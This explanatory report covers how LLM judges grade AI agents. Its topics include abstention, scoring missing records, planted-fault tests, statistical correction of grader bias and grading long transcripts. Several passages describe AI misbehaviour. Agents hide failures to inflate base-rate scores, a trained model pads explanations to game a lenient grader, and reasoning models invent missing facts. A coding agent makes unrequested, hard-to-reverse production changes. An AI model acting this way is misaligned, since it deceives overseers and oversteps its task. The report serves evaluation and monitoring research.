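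Asking whether the note was complete mostly made the judge flag more notes, whether or not they had omissions. With a yes-or-no format, it flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions and 32% of the accurate ones. Listing the facts in the transcript and checking the note for each one worked better. One version flagged 24.6% of notes with omissions and 2.7% of accurate notes, and another flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, so both still missed most omissions. Discrimination rose from at most 0.10 for the eight original designs to 0.22 and 0.31. Unlike the original designs, the second version also let the judge reason before answering, so the list may not explain all of its gain.

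*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found the same imbalance when models reviewed lists of acceptable answers. On one kind of list, a frontier model beat chance by 0.28 at catching wrongly included items and by 0.04 at finding missing ones.

For the refund agent, these results favour asking the judge "Where is the eligibility check?" over "Is anything missing?" The first question tells the judge what to look for, and a judge that can't find it has a specific reason to abstain.

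### Does training to reason discourage abstention?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer, such as what dose to give a dog when the owner hasn't stated its weight. Two models trained to reason at length abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models often expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing fact. In a separate series of models, abstention fell during the training stage that rewards answers a program can check.

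Later studies had similar findings. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) also compared reasoning models with their ordinary versions and attributed the reasoning models' weaker abstention to their reasoning training. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tested models on instructions to robots, GPT-5.4 abstained less at higher reasoning settings. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can detect internally that a problem has no solution but still fail to abstain.

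These experiments tested models answering questions or following instructions, so they are indirect evidence about graders. Long reasoning during grading can't explain the fact-checking results, because Pavlíček and colleagues turned it off and Xu turned it off or kept it to a minimum. Earlier training might still have affected them. The tendency isn't universal, since Claude Opus 5 readily abstained on steps that looked blank.

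*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) blames hallucination on scoring that gives "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer, and proposes stating in the prompt how confident a model should be before it answers. Suppose a grader loses 1 point for a wrong verdict and c points for abstaining. It should then give a verdict only if its chance of being right exceeds 1 − c, which is 80% when c = 0.2. Ordinary accuracy scoring sets c to 1. Whenever c is at least 0.5, a grader choosing between pass and fail has no reason to abstain, because the likelier verdict has at least a 50% chance of being right.

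Training can change this incentive. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining can reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy. *Abstain-R1* (2026) gives a model 0.3 points for saying "I don't know" to an unanswerable question, and more if it also identifies the missing information. It penalizes the model for refusing to answer a solvable question. A grader trained this way could tell a reviewer which missing evidence to look for.

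*VeriCUA* (2026) instead gives unresolved cases the lowest reward. Its judge can investigate further before deciding, and it loses more for a wrong verdict if it hasn't. The low reward for unresolved cases makes sense when further investigation can find the evidence, but it encourages guessing when the evidence no longer exists.

### What should an abstention count for?

A developer who wants to rank or train agents still has to turn each abstention into a score. Suppose a grader judges every recorded run correctly and abstains when there is no record, and that 70% of past runs succeeded. The table compares three ways to score the grader's abstentions for four invented agents, each with 100 runs.

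| Agent | True successes | Passed / failed / abstained | Abstention scores 0 | Abstention scores 0.7 | A person decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loses 20% of its records by chance | 70 | 56 / 24 / 20 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.70, after 20 reviews |
| Loses the same share of successes and hides every failure | 70 | 56 / 0 / 44 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.70, after 44 reviews |
| Does work that leaves no record half the time | 70 | 35 / 15 / 50 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.70, after 50 reviews |
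| Does nothing and keeps no records | 0 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.00, after 100 reviews |

If an abstention scores zero, an agent gains nothing by hiding a failure, because a visible failure also scores zero. A success earns its point only if the agent documents it, so the rule strongly encourages record-keeping. But it treats the agent that loses records by chance the same as the one that hides its failures. It also halves the score of the third agent, whose only disadvantage is that its work is hard to document, perhaps because it settles complaints by phone. An agent that succeeded in only 60 runs but recorded all of them would outrank all four. Agents trained under this rule could learn to avoid undocumented work even when it serves the customer best, or to spend effort on proof that nobody needs.

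Scoring abstentions at the base rate of 0.7 is fair to the first and third agents. But the second agent's score rises to 0.87, as in the earlier example of hidden logs, and the agent that does nothing appears as good as an honest one. The developer can't correct for this without checking what happened in each agent's unrecorded runs. Leaving abstentions out of the average is worse, because the second agent would then score 56 out of 56.

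Training experiments give some support for erring on the harsh side. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain why an access policy had allowed or blocked an action, a task where they could calculate each explanation's exact quality. One flawed grader gave credit when the cited reasons were enough to settle the decision and ignored irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three mattered. The grader's score reached 0.94 while true quality fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the exact score raised true quality to 0.87.

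For the same amount of ranking error, generous graders did 2.3 times as much damage as harsh ones. A replication also found that generous graders did more damage, but it could not determine how much more. Arunkumar and colleagues didn't test abstentions. They also cite an experiment with random errors on school maths in which wrongly failing good answers did more harm than wrongly passing bad ones. Still, the base-rate rule is generous to hidden failures in particular, and an agent could learn to produce more of them.

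Referring abstentions to a person gives every agent in the table its true score, as long as the person can find out what happened, for instance from the payment ledger. A reviewer who has only the transcript the grader saw won't be able to tell either. Referral also creates work for reviewers. The agent that hides its failures needs more than twice as many reviews as the one that loses records by chance, and no agent gains anything by documenting its successes. Honest work that is hard to document keeps its score, but it takes reviewers' time and may wait longer for a result.

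The best rule therefore depends on why the record is missing and what the score is for. If the developer's own software lost the record, the developer should restore it or leave the run out of training. If the agent could have kept a record and didn't, zero is the safer training reward, and a person should be able to overturn it. For comparing agents, developers can review a random sample of the grader's abstentions for each agent. This avoids both the unfairness of the zero rule and the loophole in the base-rate rule, and it takes fewer reviews than referring every case to a person. Developers can also publish separate scores for task success and evidence support, as *EVIDENT* (2026) does for agents that operate graphical interfaces, so that readers don't mistake a low evidence score for failed work.

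## How can a biased grader be detected and its scores corrected?

Letting a grader abstain does not remove bias from the verdicts it still gives. The two usual checks, agreement with human labels and agreement between repeated verdicts, can miss a biased grader. If 95% of runs are sound, a grader that passes every run agrees with an accurate human 95% of the time and with itself every time. Three other tests are more informative, and they measure error rates that a team can use to correct the grader's scores.

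### Grading the same runs under several views

The team first grades the same runs with different amounts of evidence, keeping the model, instructions, settings and software version fixed. It also grades some runs twice with the same evidence to learn how often verdicts change by chance. It should count the changes in each direction separately, because opposite changes cancel in an average.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested six open models as judges of agents that look up information and order care in a simulated medical records system. The judges graded 193 sound runs and 416 copies, each with one planted error, such as a tenfold overdose or a skipped laboratory check. The table shows the results when the judges had to check each step.

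| What the judges saw | Discrimination, answer unchanged | Discrimination, answer changed | Sound runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Tool calls added | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Records system's responses added | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Agent's reasoning added | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

The last row would be hard to explain from human labels alone. Judges with the full record often missed false clinical values in the agent's answer. Comparing views shows that the agent's reasoning contributed to this, because adding it lowered discrimination on those errors by 0.18. The judges probably gave the agent's account too much weight, as with the closing messages in Advani's tests.

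A team that doesn't know which of the grader's inputs matters can switch each one on and off separately. Kumar and colleagues did this with four inputs. The source document accounted for the entire increase in errors found, and stating the requirements reduced false alarms the most. Showing the question improved neither measure.

### Planting faults in sound runs

Comparing a grader's verdicts across views shows what they depend on, but not which verdict is right. To find that out, the team can follow Mohammadi and plant a single fault in a run it has verified as sound, then grade the original and the faulty version separately. The originals are needed because a grader that flags nearly everything would score very well on the faulty versions alone.

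Some edits should be harmless, to check that the grader isn't reacting to the editing itself. Ghafouri reordered fields or added a trailing zero to a number in 60 runs and found little effect on the results. The same method works on graders that don't use language models, such as the medical benchmark's own rules, which caught 91% of the planted faults overall but passed all 38 runs with a skipped laboratory check.

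Reading the grader's explanations can also help detect errors. Ghafouri reviewed 40 verdicts in which the grader had wrongly passed a run with a misreported value. In nine, the grader had noted that the value contradicted the records but passed the run anyway, so more evidence would not have helped.

Planted faults can make a grader look better than it will be in use. In Mohammadi's October tests, the judge that checked every step caught 44 of 50 planted early stops but only 6 of the 13 made by the live agent. Test sets also contain far more faults than normal traffic. Ghafouri calculates that 25% of the best judge's warnings would be correct if 1% of runs were faulty, and 63% if 5% were faulty.

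Planted faults can also vary in severity. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), published on a product page, had 16 models score 2,904 coding sessions from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic). An editing model had inserted a failure of a chosen severity into each session. In one session, an agent asked to fix a bug also ran a full production pipeline, making hard-to-reverse changes to live data. The reference severity was 8. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the violation but scored it 2, while GPT-5.5 scored it 7.

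For most models, averaging several scores from the same model barely brought the result closer to the reference, because averaging cancels random noise but not consistent bias. Averaging scores from different companies' models helped more. Agreement between models was a poor guide to accuracy, since Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with each other more closely than any model agreed with the reference.

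The "known" severities are not fully certain, because the final reference scores were set by a pipeline of language models that was told what had been inserted. Apollo Research's staff adjusted the pipeline until it matched their judgement in 99 of 100 cases they reviewed by hand, but they warn that it may share biases with the models it was used to test.

### Submitting blank or irrelevant input

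For the third test, the team removes the evidence altogether or swaps in the record of a different run. The grader should answer that it can't tell. A grader that passes blank work is lenient by default, and one that fails it is harsh. Repeating the verdict wouldn't reveal either bias, and human labels usually wouldn't either, because they come from people who had something to read. Xia and colleagues studied steps that were accidentally blank and found that some judges abstained while others objected to almost anything. They recommend reporting abstentions separately from verdicts that nothing was wrong.

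Giving a grader irrelevant evidence tests whether it can detect that the evidence doesn't belong to the work. Kumar and colleagues' judge could not do this reliably, since it made many more false complaints when given the source for another question.

The team should also test the software that prepares the input. In Xia and colleagues' pipeline, the files with blank steps matched their recorded digital fingerprints, and two separately written checking programs reported no problems. The matching fingerprints showed only that the files hadn't changed since the software created them. A better test, which doesn't require a judge, is to create a message whose only content is a tool call, run it through the software, and compare the output with the original.

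Xia and colleagues also deliberately made a required check fail, then let the pipeline continue. The defective file still reached the program standing in for the judge. Three added controls stopped 18 of 19 constructed faults before that program read anything. The remaining fault was a leftover script that never ran.

### Analysing the tests together

These tests produce verdicts that vary by grader, view, agent and run. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute propose a way to separate such influences. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, treat each score as the outcome of a regression, a statistical model that estimates how much each factor contributes. For scores from 1 to 10, the basic form is

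φ = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × model being graded,

where φ is a position on a continuous scale that estimated cut-off points divide into the ten scores. A further term for each combination of grader and model can show whether a grader favours its own model family. The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each effect.

The regression can also explain disagreement that an agreement score only measures. In one simulated example, human and AI graders appeared to disagree badly. Once Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's average harshness or leniency, agreement rose substantially, so most of the disagreement came from consistent bias.

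Their examples all use simulated data and none includes the view, but the view could enter as another variable. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* explains that the approach also handles pass-or-fail outcomes, for which a suitable model would be

log odds of a pass = β₀ + β_S × sound + β_V × partial + β_SV × sound × partial.

Here "sound" is 1 for a sound run and 0 for a faulty one, and "partial" is 1 for the partial view and 0 for the fuller one. β_V measures how hiding evidence changes the chance that a faulty run passes. β_SV measures how much that change differs for sound runs.

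The invented grader passed 90% of sound runs and 10% of faulty ones with the fuller view, but 50% of each with the partial view. Its average pass rate is 50% under both views, so a regression with only a view term would show no effect. The model that includes the interaction between soundness and view gives β_V = 2.2 and β_SV = −4.4, which shows that the partial view raised the pass rate for faulty runs and lowered it for sound ones.

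A real analysis would need a term for each run, because the same run appears under several views. It could also include grader-by-view terms, to find graders that become harsher when evidence is missing, and agent-by-view terms, to find agents that benefit from the missing evidence. But the analysis can't show which runs are sound, so that information has to come from planted faults or from people.

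### Correcting the reported failure rate

Once a team knows how often its grader errs, it can correct the overall failure rate by reversing the earlier formula for the reported rate,

y = t·x + f·(1 − x),

where x is the true failure rate, and t and f are the shares of faulty and sound runs flagged. Subtracting f from both sides gives y − f = (t − f)·x, so

x = (y − f) / (t − f).

Statisticians call t the sensitivity and 1 − f the specificity. In those terms,

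true failure rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The Rogan-Gladen formula, published in 1978 for medical screening tests, estimates the true failure rate from the share of runs a grader flags and the grader's known error rates. Suppose a grader catches one failure in five, has a specificity of 0.98 and flags 5% of runs. The corrected failure rate is (0.05 + 0.98 − 1)/(0.20 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.03/0.18, or about 17%. Of 1,000 runs, 167 failed, and the grader's 50 flags consist of 33 of those failures and 17 of the 833 sound runs.

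The denominator is the grader's discrimination. When it is zero, the formula is undefined, because the grader flags the same share of runs however many have failed. A grader that reads only the reply has zero discrimination for faults that leave the reply unchanged. More verdicts of the same kind can't help, so the team needs new evidence, such as the tool log or the database.

A small denominator also magnifies errors in the observed rate. With a discrimination of 0.18, an error of one percentage point becomes 5.6 points in the corrected rate. The table shows how the corrected rate depends on the grader's error rates when the observed rate is 5%.

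| Specificity | Sensitivity 0.10 | Sensitivity 0.20 | Sensitivity 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 50% | 25% | 13% |
| 0.98 | 38% | 17% | 8% |
| 0.96 | 17% | 6% | 3% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Measuring specificity this precisely takes many sound runs. Mohammadi's best judge flagged none of 100 sound runs, but its true false-alarm rate could have been as high as 3.6%. For a grader with a sensitivity of 0.20 and an observed rate of 5%, that uncertainty alone means the corrected rate could be anywhere from 9% to 25%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) based one specificity estimate on three labels, and three of the four rates corrected with it came out below zero.

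### Error rates that don't transfer

The formula also assumes that the grader's error rates are the same in the test and in use, which fails if the grader sees more of the record in one than in the other. With the full record, Ghafouri's judges flagged 6% of sound runs and had an overall discrimination of 0.75. With only the final answer, they flagged about 54% of sound runs. If a team applied the full-record error rates to answer-only verdicts, the formula would give a failure rate of (0.54 − 0.06)/0.75 = 64% even if every run were sound. A team whose software cuts long transcripts should therefore measure error rates and correct scores separately for cut and uncut transcripts.

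A grader's error rates can change from one task to another because its sensitivity is an average over many kinds of failure. If developers fix the failures that the grader catches easily, its sensitivity to the remaining ones will be lower. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 labelled pairs to correct a classifier's results on 65,704 pairs from different reviewers. The labelled set contained no comparisons between two human reviewers, so the paper calls it a "plausible but untested assumption" that the error rates transfer to those cases.

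A grader's error rates can also differ between the models it grades. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large mark answers to biology questions. Mistral's discrimination was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but Mistral's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points.

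The shared correction could not have fixed this, because it assumes the same error rates for both models. f then cancels, and the corrected gap is the raw gap divided by the discrimination, so a gap in the wrong direction gets larger. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's sensitivity, specificity and discrimination with their uncertainty, and checking whether discrimination differs between models before applying the same correction to them.

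### The system that caught one problem in five

The one-in-five figure comes from *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), which studied an ordering agent for a Singapore coffee brand. The agent was in production, but a test program generated the conversations, most of which had five to nine customer turns. An analyst read the transcripts and tool calls to find recurring problems. The automated system had captured about 18% of these across batches, including 2 of 9 in one batch. In a batch of 100 conversations, its pass-or-fail gate flagged none, while human review confirmed 23 defects.

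Many of the missed defects spanned several turns. In one test, the customer reviewed the cart, mentioned a dairy allergy and asked the agent to confirm the order anyway. The agent's final reply may look fine on its own, so a grader has to compare the allergy with what is already in the cart. In another test, "confirm my order" referred to a proposal made before two unrelated questions about caffeine and strength.

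The scoring scheme made this worse because the judge could mark down only three things: understanding of the customer's intent, brand voice and personalisation. Half of the 30 recurring problems were in areas with no category, such as keeping track of the cart. In 220 conversations, the judge wrote 114 notes describing faults in the cart or order confirmation, and 113 of those conversations lost marks for brand voice. The gate did not use the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

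The one-in-five figure therefore describes the whole system and is weak evidence of what the judge could detect. Connecting the judge's notes to the gate might not solve the problem. The judge noted a suspected bug in 57% of the 220 conversations. When two people independently reviewed 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, which together made 16 different conversations. If the two sets of conversations are comparable, many of the judge's notes were false alarms.

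The study also shows that the Rogan-Gladen formula stops working when a gate reports no failures. The gate reported none in the 100 conversations, so the corrected rate would be zero if specificity were perfect and negative otherwise. Zhang and colleagues conclude that only independent human data can show how many failures such a gate has missed. They also caution that their figure counts recurring problems instead of individual failures, and that they never measured specificity. The corrected rate of 17% above is therefore an illustration, not an estimate of this agent's failure rate.

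### Combining a few human audits with many AI grades

Instead of estimating the grader's error rates and inverting them, a team can have people audit a random sample and measure directly how far the grader is off. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the two approaches. The second, prediction-powered inference, estimates the failure rate as

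h + λ × (y_all − y_audited),

where h is the failure rate that people find in the audited runs, and the other two terms are the grader's failure rates for all the other runs and for the audited ones. Suppose people find failures in 18% of the audited runs, and the grader flags 6% of those runs but 5% of the rest. The audit sample probably contains slightly more failures than usual. With λ = 1, the estimate is 18% + (5% − 6%) = 17%. A refined version, PPI++, chooses λ to minimise the uncertainty, so it gives a poor grader little weight.

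The table shows the standard error of each estimate, in percentage points, for 5,000 AI-graded runs and 200 audited ones, with a true failure rate of 17%. The standard errors are calculated with Chen and colleagues' variance formulas. The Rogan-Gladen correction uses the grader's error rates from the same 200 audits.

| Grader | Audits alone | Rogan-Gladen | λ = 1 | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 0.20, specificity 0.98 | 2.7 | 8.4 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
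| Sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.90 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |

With the weaker grader, 5,000 AI grades add almost nothing to the 200 audits, and the Rogan-Gladen correction makes the estimate much worse. With the stronger grader, PPI++ reduces the uncertainty about as much as doubling the number of audits would.

Chen and colleagues found a similar contrast in real data, where two judges predicted which of two models' answers people had preferred. With human votes for 10% of the comparisons, the 90% intervals for the win rate were 76 to 96 percentage points wide using Rogan-Gladen, which makes them almost useless, and 27 to 30 points wide using PPI++. However, PPI++ can't always correct for a poor judge. In Fiedler's biology test, it correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead, at 13 to 15 points.

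Other methods concern how people collect and combine the labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) divides labelling between types of response to narrow the interval. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines human and AI labels by constrained maximum likelihood, which finds the best-fitting failure rate within set limits. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) covers rankings in which earlier human votes influence which models people compare next.

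The basic method requires the team to audit a random sample of runs, including runs that the grader passed. Auditing only flagged runs would reveal false alarms but not missed failures. The auditors also need more evidence than the grader had, or the corrected scores will still count failures that neither could see as sound work.

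## How can long tasks be graded when no grader can read everything?

Human auditors can fill in what a grader missed only if they can read the full record themselves, and the longest runs are too long for anyone to read. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris et al., 2026) describes a run in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 had to turn a research brief into a finished machine-learning paper. The lead agent made 554 tool calls and started 79 sub-agents. The run produced about 13 million tokens, so a grader with a million-token context window could read less than 8% of the text. The sub-agents' work made up 89% of the tokens, and a grader that read only the lead agent's part would miss all of it.

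The agent's own view was partial too. Its software compacted the context eight times during the run, replacing older messages with a shorter version to free up space. Anything the agent wrote later about its early work may therefore rest on a summary. Pilditch and colleagues point out that a final score on such a run does not show abandoned strategies, recoveries from mistakes or attempts to game the evaluation.

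### The arithmetic of reading a sample

A grader that can read only 12,000 characters of a 200,000-character transcript sees 6% of it. If it reads short excerpts chosen at random, it has a 6% chance of seeing a fault in a single place. If the transcript has five such faults, the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.94⁵, or about 27%. Some faults show only when the grader compares two distant passages, such as an allergy the customer mentions early and an order the agent confirms much later. The chance of seeing both passages is 0.06², or about 0.4%.

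| Share of transcript read | Sees a single fault | Sees at least one of five | Sees both halves of a two-part fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 6% | 27% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 25% | 76% | 6% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | 25% |
| 90% | 90% | over 99% | 81% |

These figures are upper limits on detection, since a grader can see a fault without recognising it.

A clean sample is therefore weak evidence about any one run. If 70% of runs succeed and every failed run contains one fault in one place, an ideal grader that finds nothing wrong in its 6% should raise its estimate of the chance that the run succeeded only from 0.70 to 0.71. Samples work better for estimating how often an agent fails. If 300 of 1,000 runs are faulty, a grader that recognises every fault it sees would find about 18. Dividing 18 by 0.06 gives an estimate of 300 faulty runs, with a standard error of roughly 70.

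If the software keeps only the first and last 6,000 characters, the grader can't see any faults in the 188,000 characters between them. Grading the run again doesn't help, because the software makes the same cut each time. An agent in training could also learn that the grader never sees faults in the middle, whereas with random excerpts the grader could see a fault anywhere in the run.

Seventeen graders, each reading a different stretch of the transcript, could together cover all 200,000 characters and see every fault that sits in one place. But some faults show only when two passages are read together, and if those passages are placed at random, the same grader would see both only about 6% of the time. Using more graders also produces more false alarms: if each grader wrongly flags 2% of sound stretches, about 29% of sound transcripts would receive at least one flag.

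### When the whole transcript fits

A larger input limit removes the need to sample, but graders often judge long transcripts badly even when they receive all of the text. The graders that Wang and colleagues tested were fairly steady on runs of under 4,000 tokens. Above 32,000 tokens, their accuracy dropped sharply and several did worse than chance. Graders that compared two runs lost the most accuracy, probably because they had twice as much to read. Graders often failed to penalise a safety violation at the end of a long series of otherwise helpful and harmless turns. When the user changed the request partway through, weak graders tended to give credit for completing the original plan.

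*AgentProcessBench* (2026), which tests whether models can label each step of an agent's run as good, neutral or bad, found a similar decline. On the longest quarter of runs, accuracy on individual steps fell by 4 to 13 percentage points, depending on the model, and accuracy at finding the first error fell by 11 to 22. Accuracy stayed relatively stable for a version of Gemini that reasoned before answering, but fell substantially for the version that didn't.

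*DeFA* (2026) describes a method for finding the step that caused a failure. On one benchmark, the method picked the right step in 45.8% of runs with 11 to 32 steps, but only 17.2% of runs with 33 to 130 steps. Part of this decline may come from the task itself, because a longer run has more steps to choose from. Picking at random would succeed 3% to 9% of the time in the shorter group and 1% to 3% in the longer one. Long runs may also involve harder tasks or subtler errors.

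*The Oversight Gap* (2026) avoids this problem by generating artificial transcripts of 2 to 64 turns. The decisive detail always came at the midpoint, and the surrounding turns were unrelated to the right answer. When a single transcript did not contain enough information to answer the question, monitors scored between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length, as they should. The task became solvable when the monitors had a pair of records and a rule to apply. Two of the seven monitors were then near-perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones. Their short-session scores did not predict this drop, and the average across all seven showed a gentle decline that no individual monitor followed. A team therefore has to test its own grader at the lengths the grader will encounter in use.

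### Summaries that drop the deciding fact

A summary covers the whole run in less detail, but its writer has to guess which details the verdict will depend on. The digest for Im's verifier kept text based on its position and length, so it omitted the order status and the proof of identity relevant to two wrongly refused requests.

The effect of a wrong refusal depended on how the software responded to it. In the mildest set-up, the software recorded the refusal and let the change go ahead. In the next, the agent could revise its action twice, and then the last draft went ahead anyway. In the strictest, which both traced episodes used, the software blocked the change and ended the conversation. The software blocked the change in one episode, and in the other the agent gave up after three refusals. The benchmark failed both runs, but the LLM judge, which read a polite conversation in each case,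 passed them.

In retail runs by the stronger agent, GPT-4.1, the strictest safeguards turned 17 successes into failures and 4 failures into successes, according to the simple write check. The difference was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests, and Im did not repeat the experiment with a repaired digest. But the limit of 800 characters per message was too short for 59.4% of retail tool results and only 27.5% of airline ones, so a team that developed its digest on airline conversations could easily conclude that the digest was safe.

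Pilditch and colleagues' software, also called Transect, links its summary of a run to the original text. It places the run on a timeline and extracts recorded events, such as context compactions, without using a model. Language models then label the phases of work, and each label links to the turns it describes. For the research run, the labels showed mostly operational work and manuscript writing, with little sign of a sustained period of forming hypotheses, a pattern that a reader of the finished paper might have missed.

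The links let a reviewer check a label but don't show what the labels left out. Transect's tool for classifying sub-agents, for instance, uses the instructions they received, which may differ from what they did.

### Checking the grader's input

Xia and colleagues found that their own software had given judges blank steps. They then set out four requirements, which they call obligations, for any software that prepares a judge's input. The table pairs each obligation with a defect they found and the control they tested. The last column shows how many of the 19 constructed faults each control was the first to stop.

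| Obligation | Defect | Control | Faults stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required content survives conversion to text | Tool calls vanished | Restore the calls | Tested separately |
| Checking programs cover every requirement | Both programs accepted a tool result that belonged to no call | Match results to calls as well as calls to results | 3 |
| A failed check stops later use | Later stages used the output of a failed build | Stop after any failure | 11 |
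| The judge reads exactly what the software last checked | A file changed after its check still reached the reader | Check again just before use | 4 |

Both checking programs had gaps that did not show in their clean reports. They confirmed that every tool call had a result, but not that every result had a tool call. One program also compared a file's digital fingerprint with an expected value that it had just computed from the same text, so this check could never fail. The added controls later stopped 18 faults. Without those controls, 14 of the 18 had led the program standing in for the judge to read altered or outdated material.

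These results come from one pipeline. Xia and colleagues developed the controls on the same 30 runs and knew the code when they wrote the faults, so the result of 18 out of 19 does not predict how the method would perform on other systems. They plan to test it on two independent pipelines.

For a long run, someone must also decide what counts as required content. Im's digest contained exactly what its code specified, so a fingerprint check would have found nothing wrong. A rule requiring the order's status whenever the verifier judges an order change would have caught the omission. Developers can write such rules for a refund procedure, but doing so for a research project would be much harder because nobody can list the important moments in advance.

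### Graders that look for evidence

A grader with tools can search for the evidence it needs instead of relying on what someone selected. You and colleagues describe the process as a loop. At each turn t, the grader chooses a check aₜ, such as opening a file, and receives a result oₜ. It then updates its working notes s and finally gives a verdict based on them:

sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ), ŷ = g(s_T).

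The amount of reading then depends on how many checks the question needs, which may be far smaller than the length of the log.

*AJ-Bench* compares such graders with ordinary LLM judges on 516 runs of tasks involving web research, files, databases and office software. For all but the web tasks, the benchmark repeats the agent's recorded actions to rebuild the final environment, which the grader can then inspect by listing folders, querying a database or operating the program. In one web task, the agent had to name films released on the same day in China and the United States, and the grader opened the cited pages to compare the dates.

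Tools raised the average F1 score of GPT-5-mini from 59.0 to 72.4 and that of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 64.5 to 77.3, on a scale from 0 to 100. The best ordinary judge, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75.1, so only DeepSeek-V3.2 with tools beat it. F1 rewards passing sound work, so a lenient judge can still score well. On the office tasks, where half the runs succeeded, a judge that passed everything would score about 67. The benchmark's published error rates are more informative. The table shows these rates for DeepSeek-V3.2 without and with tools, and the discrimination calculated from them.

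| Task | Faulty work passed | Sound work failed | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad web search | 44% → 41% | 30% → 17% | 0.26 → 0.42 |
| Deep web search | 21% → 36% | 49% → 17% | 0.30 → 0.47 |
| Files | 50% → 49% | 30% → 9% | 0.20 → 0.42 |
| Databases | 70% → 57% | 11% → 6% | 0.19 → 0.37 |
| Slides | 11% → 11% | 54% → 21% | 0.35 → 0.68 |
| Documents | 39% → 28% | 25% → 17% | 0.36 → 0.56 |
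| Spreadsheets | 33% → 19% | 28% → 21% | 0.39 → 0.60 |

With tools, DeepSeek got better at telling sound work from faulty work on every kind of task, as GPT-5-mini did. Most of DeepSeek's gain came from passing sound work that it had previously failed. It still passed about half of the faulty file runs, and on deep web searches it passed more faulty work than before. A team that wants fewer false passes may therefore gain less from tools than the F1 scores suggest.

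Most of DeepSeek's remaining errors came after it had gathered evidence. Misread tool results and faulty reasoning from correct evidence made up 78% to 100% of its mistakes, depending on the task. In one case, the agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a new folder. The grader confirmed that one copy of each pair was still in the old folder and considered the strict reading of the instruction, but accepted the agent's looser one. In another, the grader found that a required file was missing and wrote that the agent had not created it, yet the recorded verdict was a pass.

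The benefit also depends on how developers build the grader. With tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 on the file tasks fell from 69.8 to 62.7. When GPT-5-mini ran in a different agent framework, its score on broad web searches fell to 51.1, below the 60.8 it scored without tools.

Graders with tools may still see only part of the evidence. *AJ-Bench* found that web pages were often too long, so the grader's own model first summarised each page and the grader read only the summary. Any detail the summary leaves out is lost, much like the order status in Im's digest. The benchmark excludes tasks whose answers change quickly and desktop tasks with unstable screens, but in a live system the evidence may change before the grader looks.

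Investigating takes more resources than reading. *DeFA* averaged 8.7 model calls per run. In *AJ-Bench*, each office run needed its own cloud machine, and budget constraints limited the main comparison to two models with tools. Allowing more turns improved the *AJ-Bench* scores, most of all when the limit was low. Increasing reasoning was a less reliable way to improve them, as GPT-5-mini scored 76.0 at its medium setting and 73.8 at its high one.

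To limit cost, a grader can investigate only the runs that a cheaper check flags as suspicious. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists such layers for internal monitoring, starting with probes of a model's internal activity, then a model-based reviewer, then an investigative agent. However good its tools are, the investigator can't catch faulty runs that the first check misses. If the first check catches 60% of faulty runs and the investigator confirms 90% of those, the system catches 54%.

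### Checking the final state

A program can check the final state, such as whether the customer's balance is correct, as quickly after 2,000 steps as after 20. Im's simple write check needs even less information. Im suggests that teams run it on every new version of an agent and have people review only the episodes whose result has changed.

A correct final state can hide a faulty procedure, as in the refund without an eligibility check. Rabinovich and colleagues (2026), whom Im cites, found that in the airline tasks of tau2-bench, 8% to 17% of calls that changed data broke the policy even when the final state matched the answer key. Im also found that the benchmark's comparison of final states agreed with human labels of policy compliance in 65.3% of episodes, less than the 68.8% agreement from calling every episode compliant. The annotators often disagreed about compliance, so this comparison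 is less certain than the one for task success.

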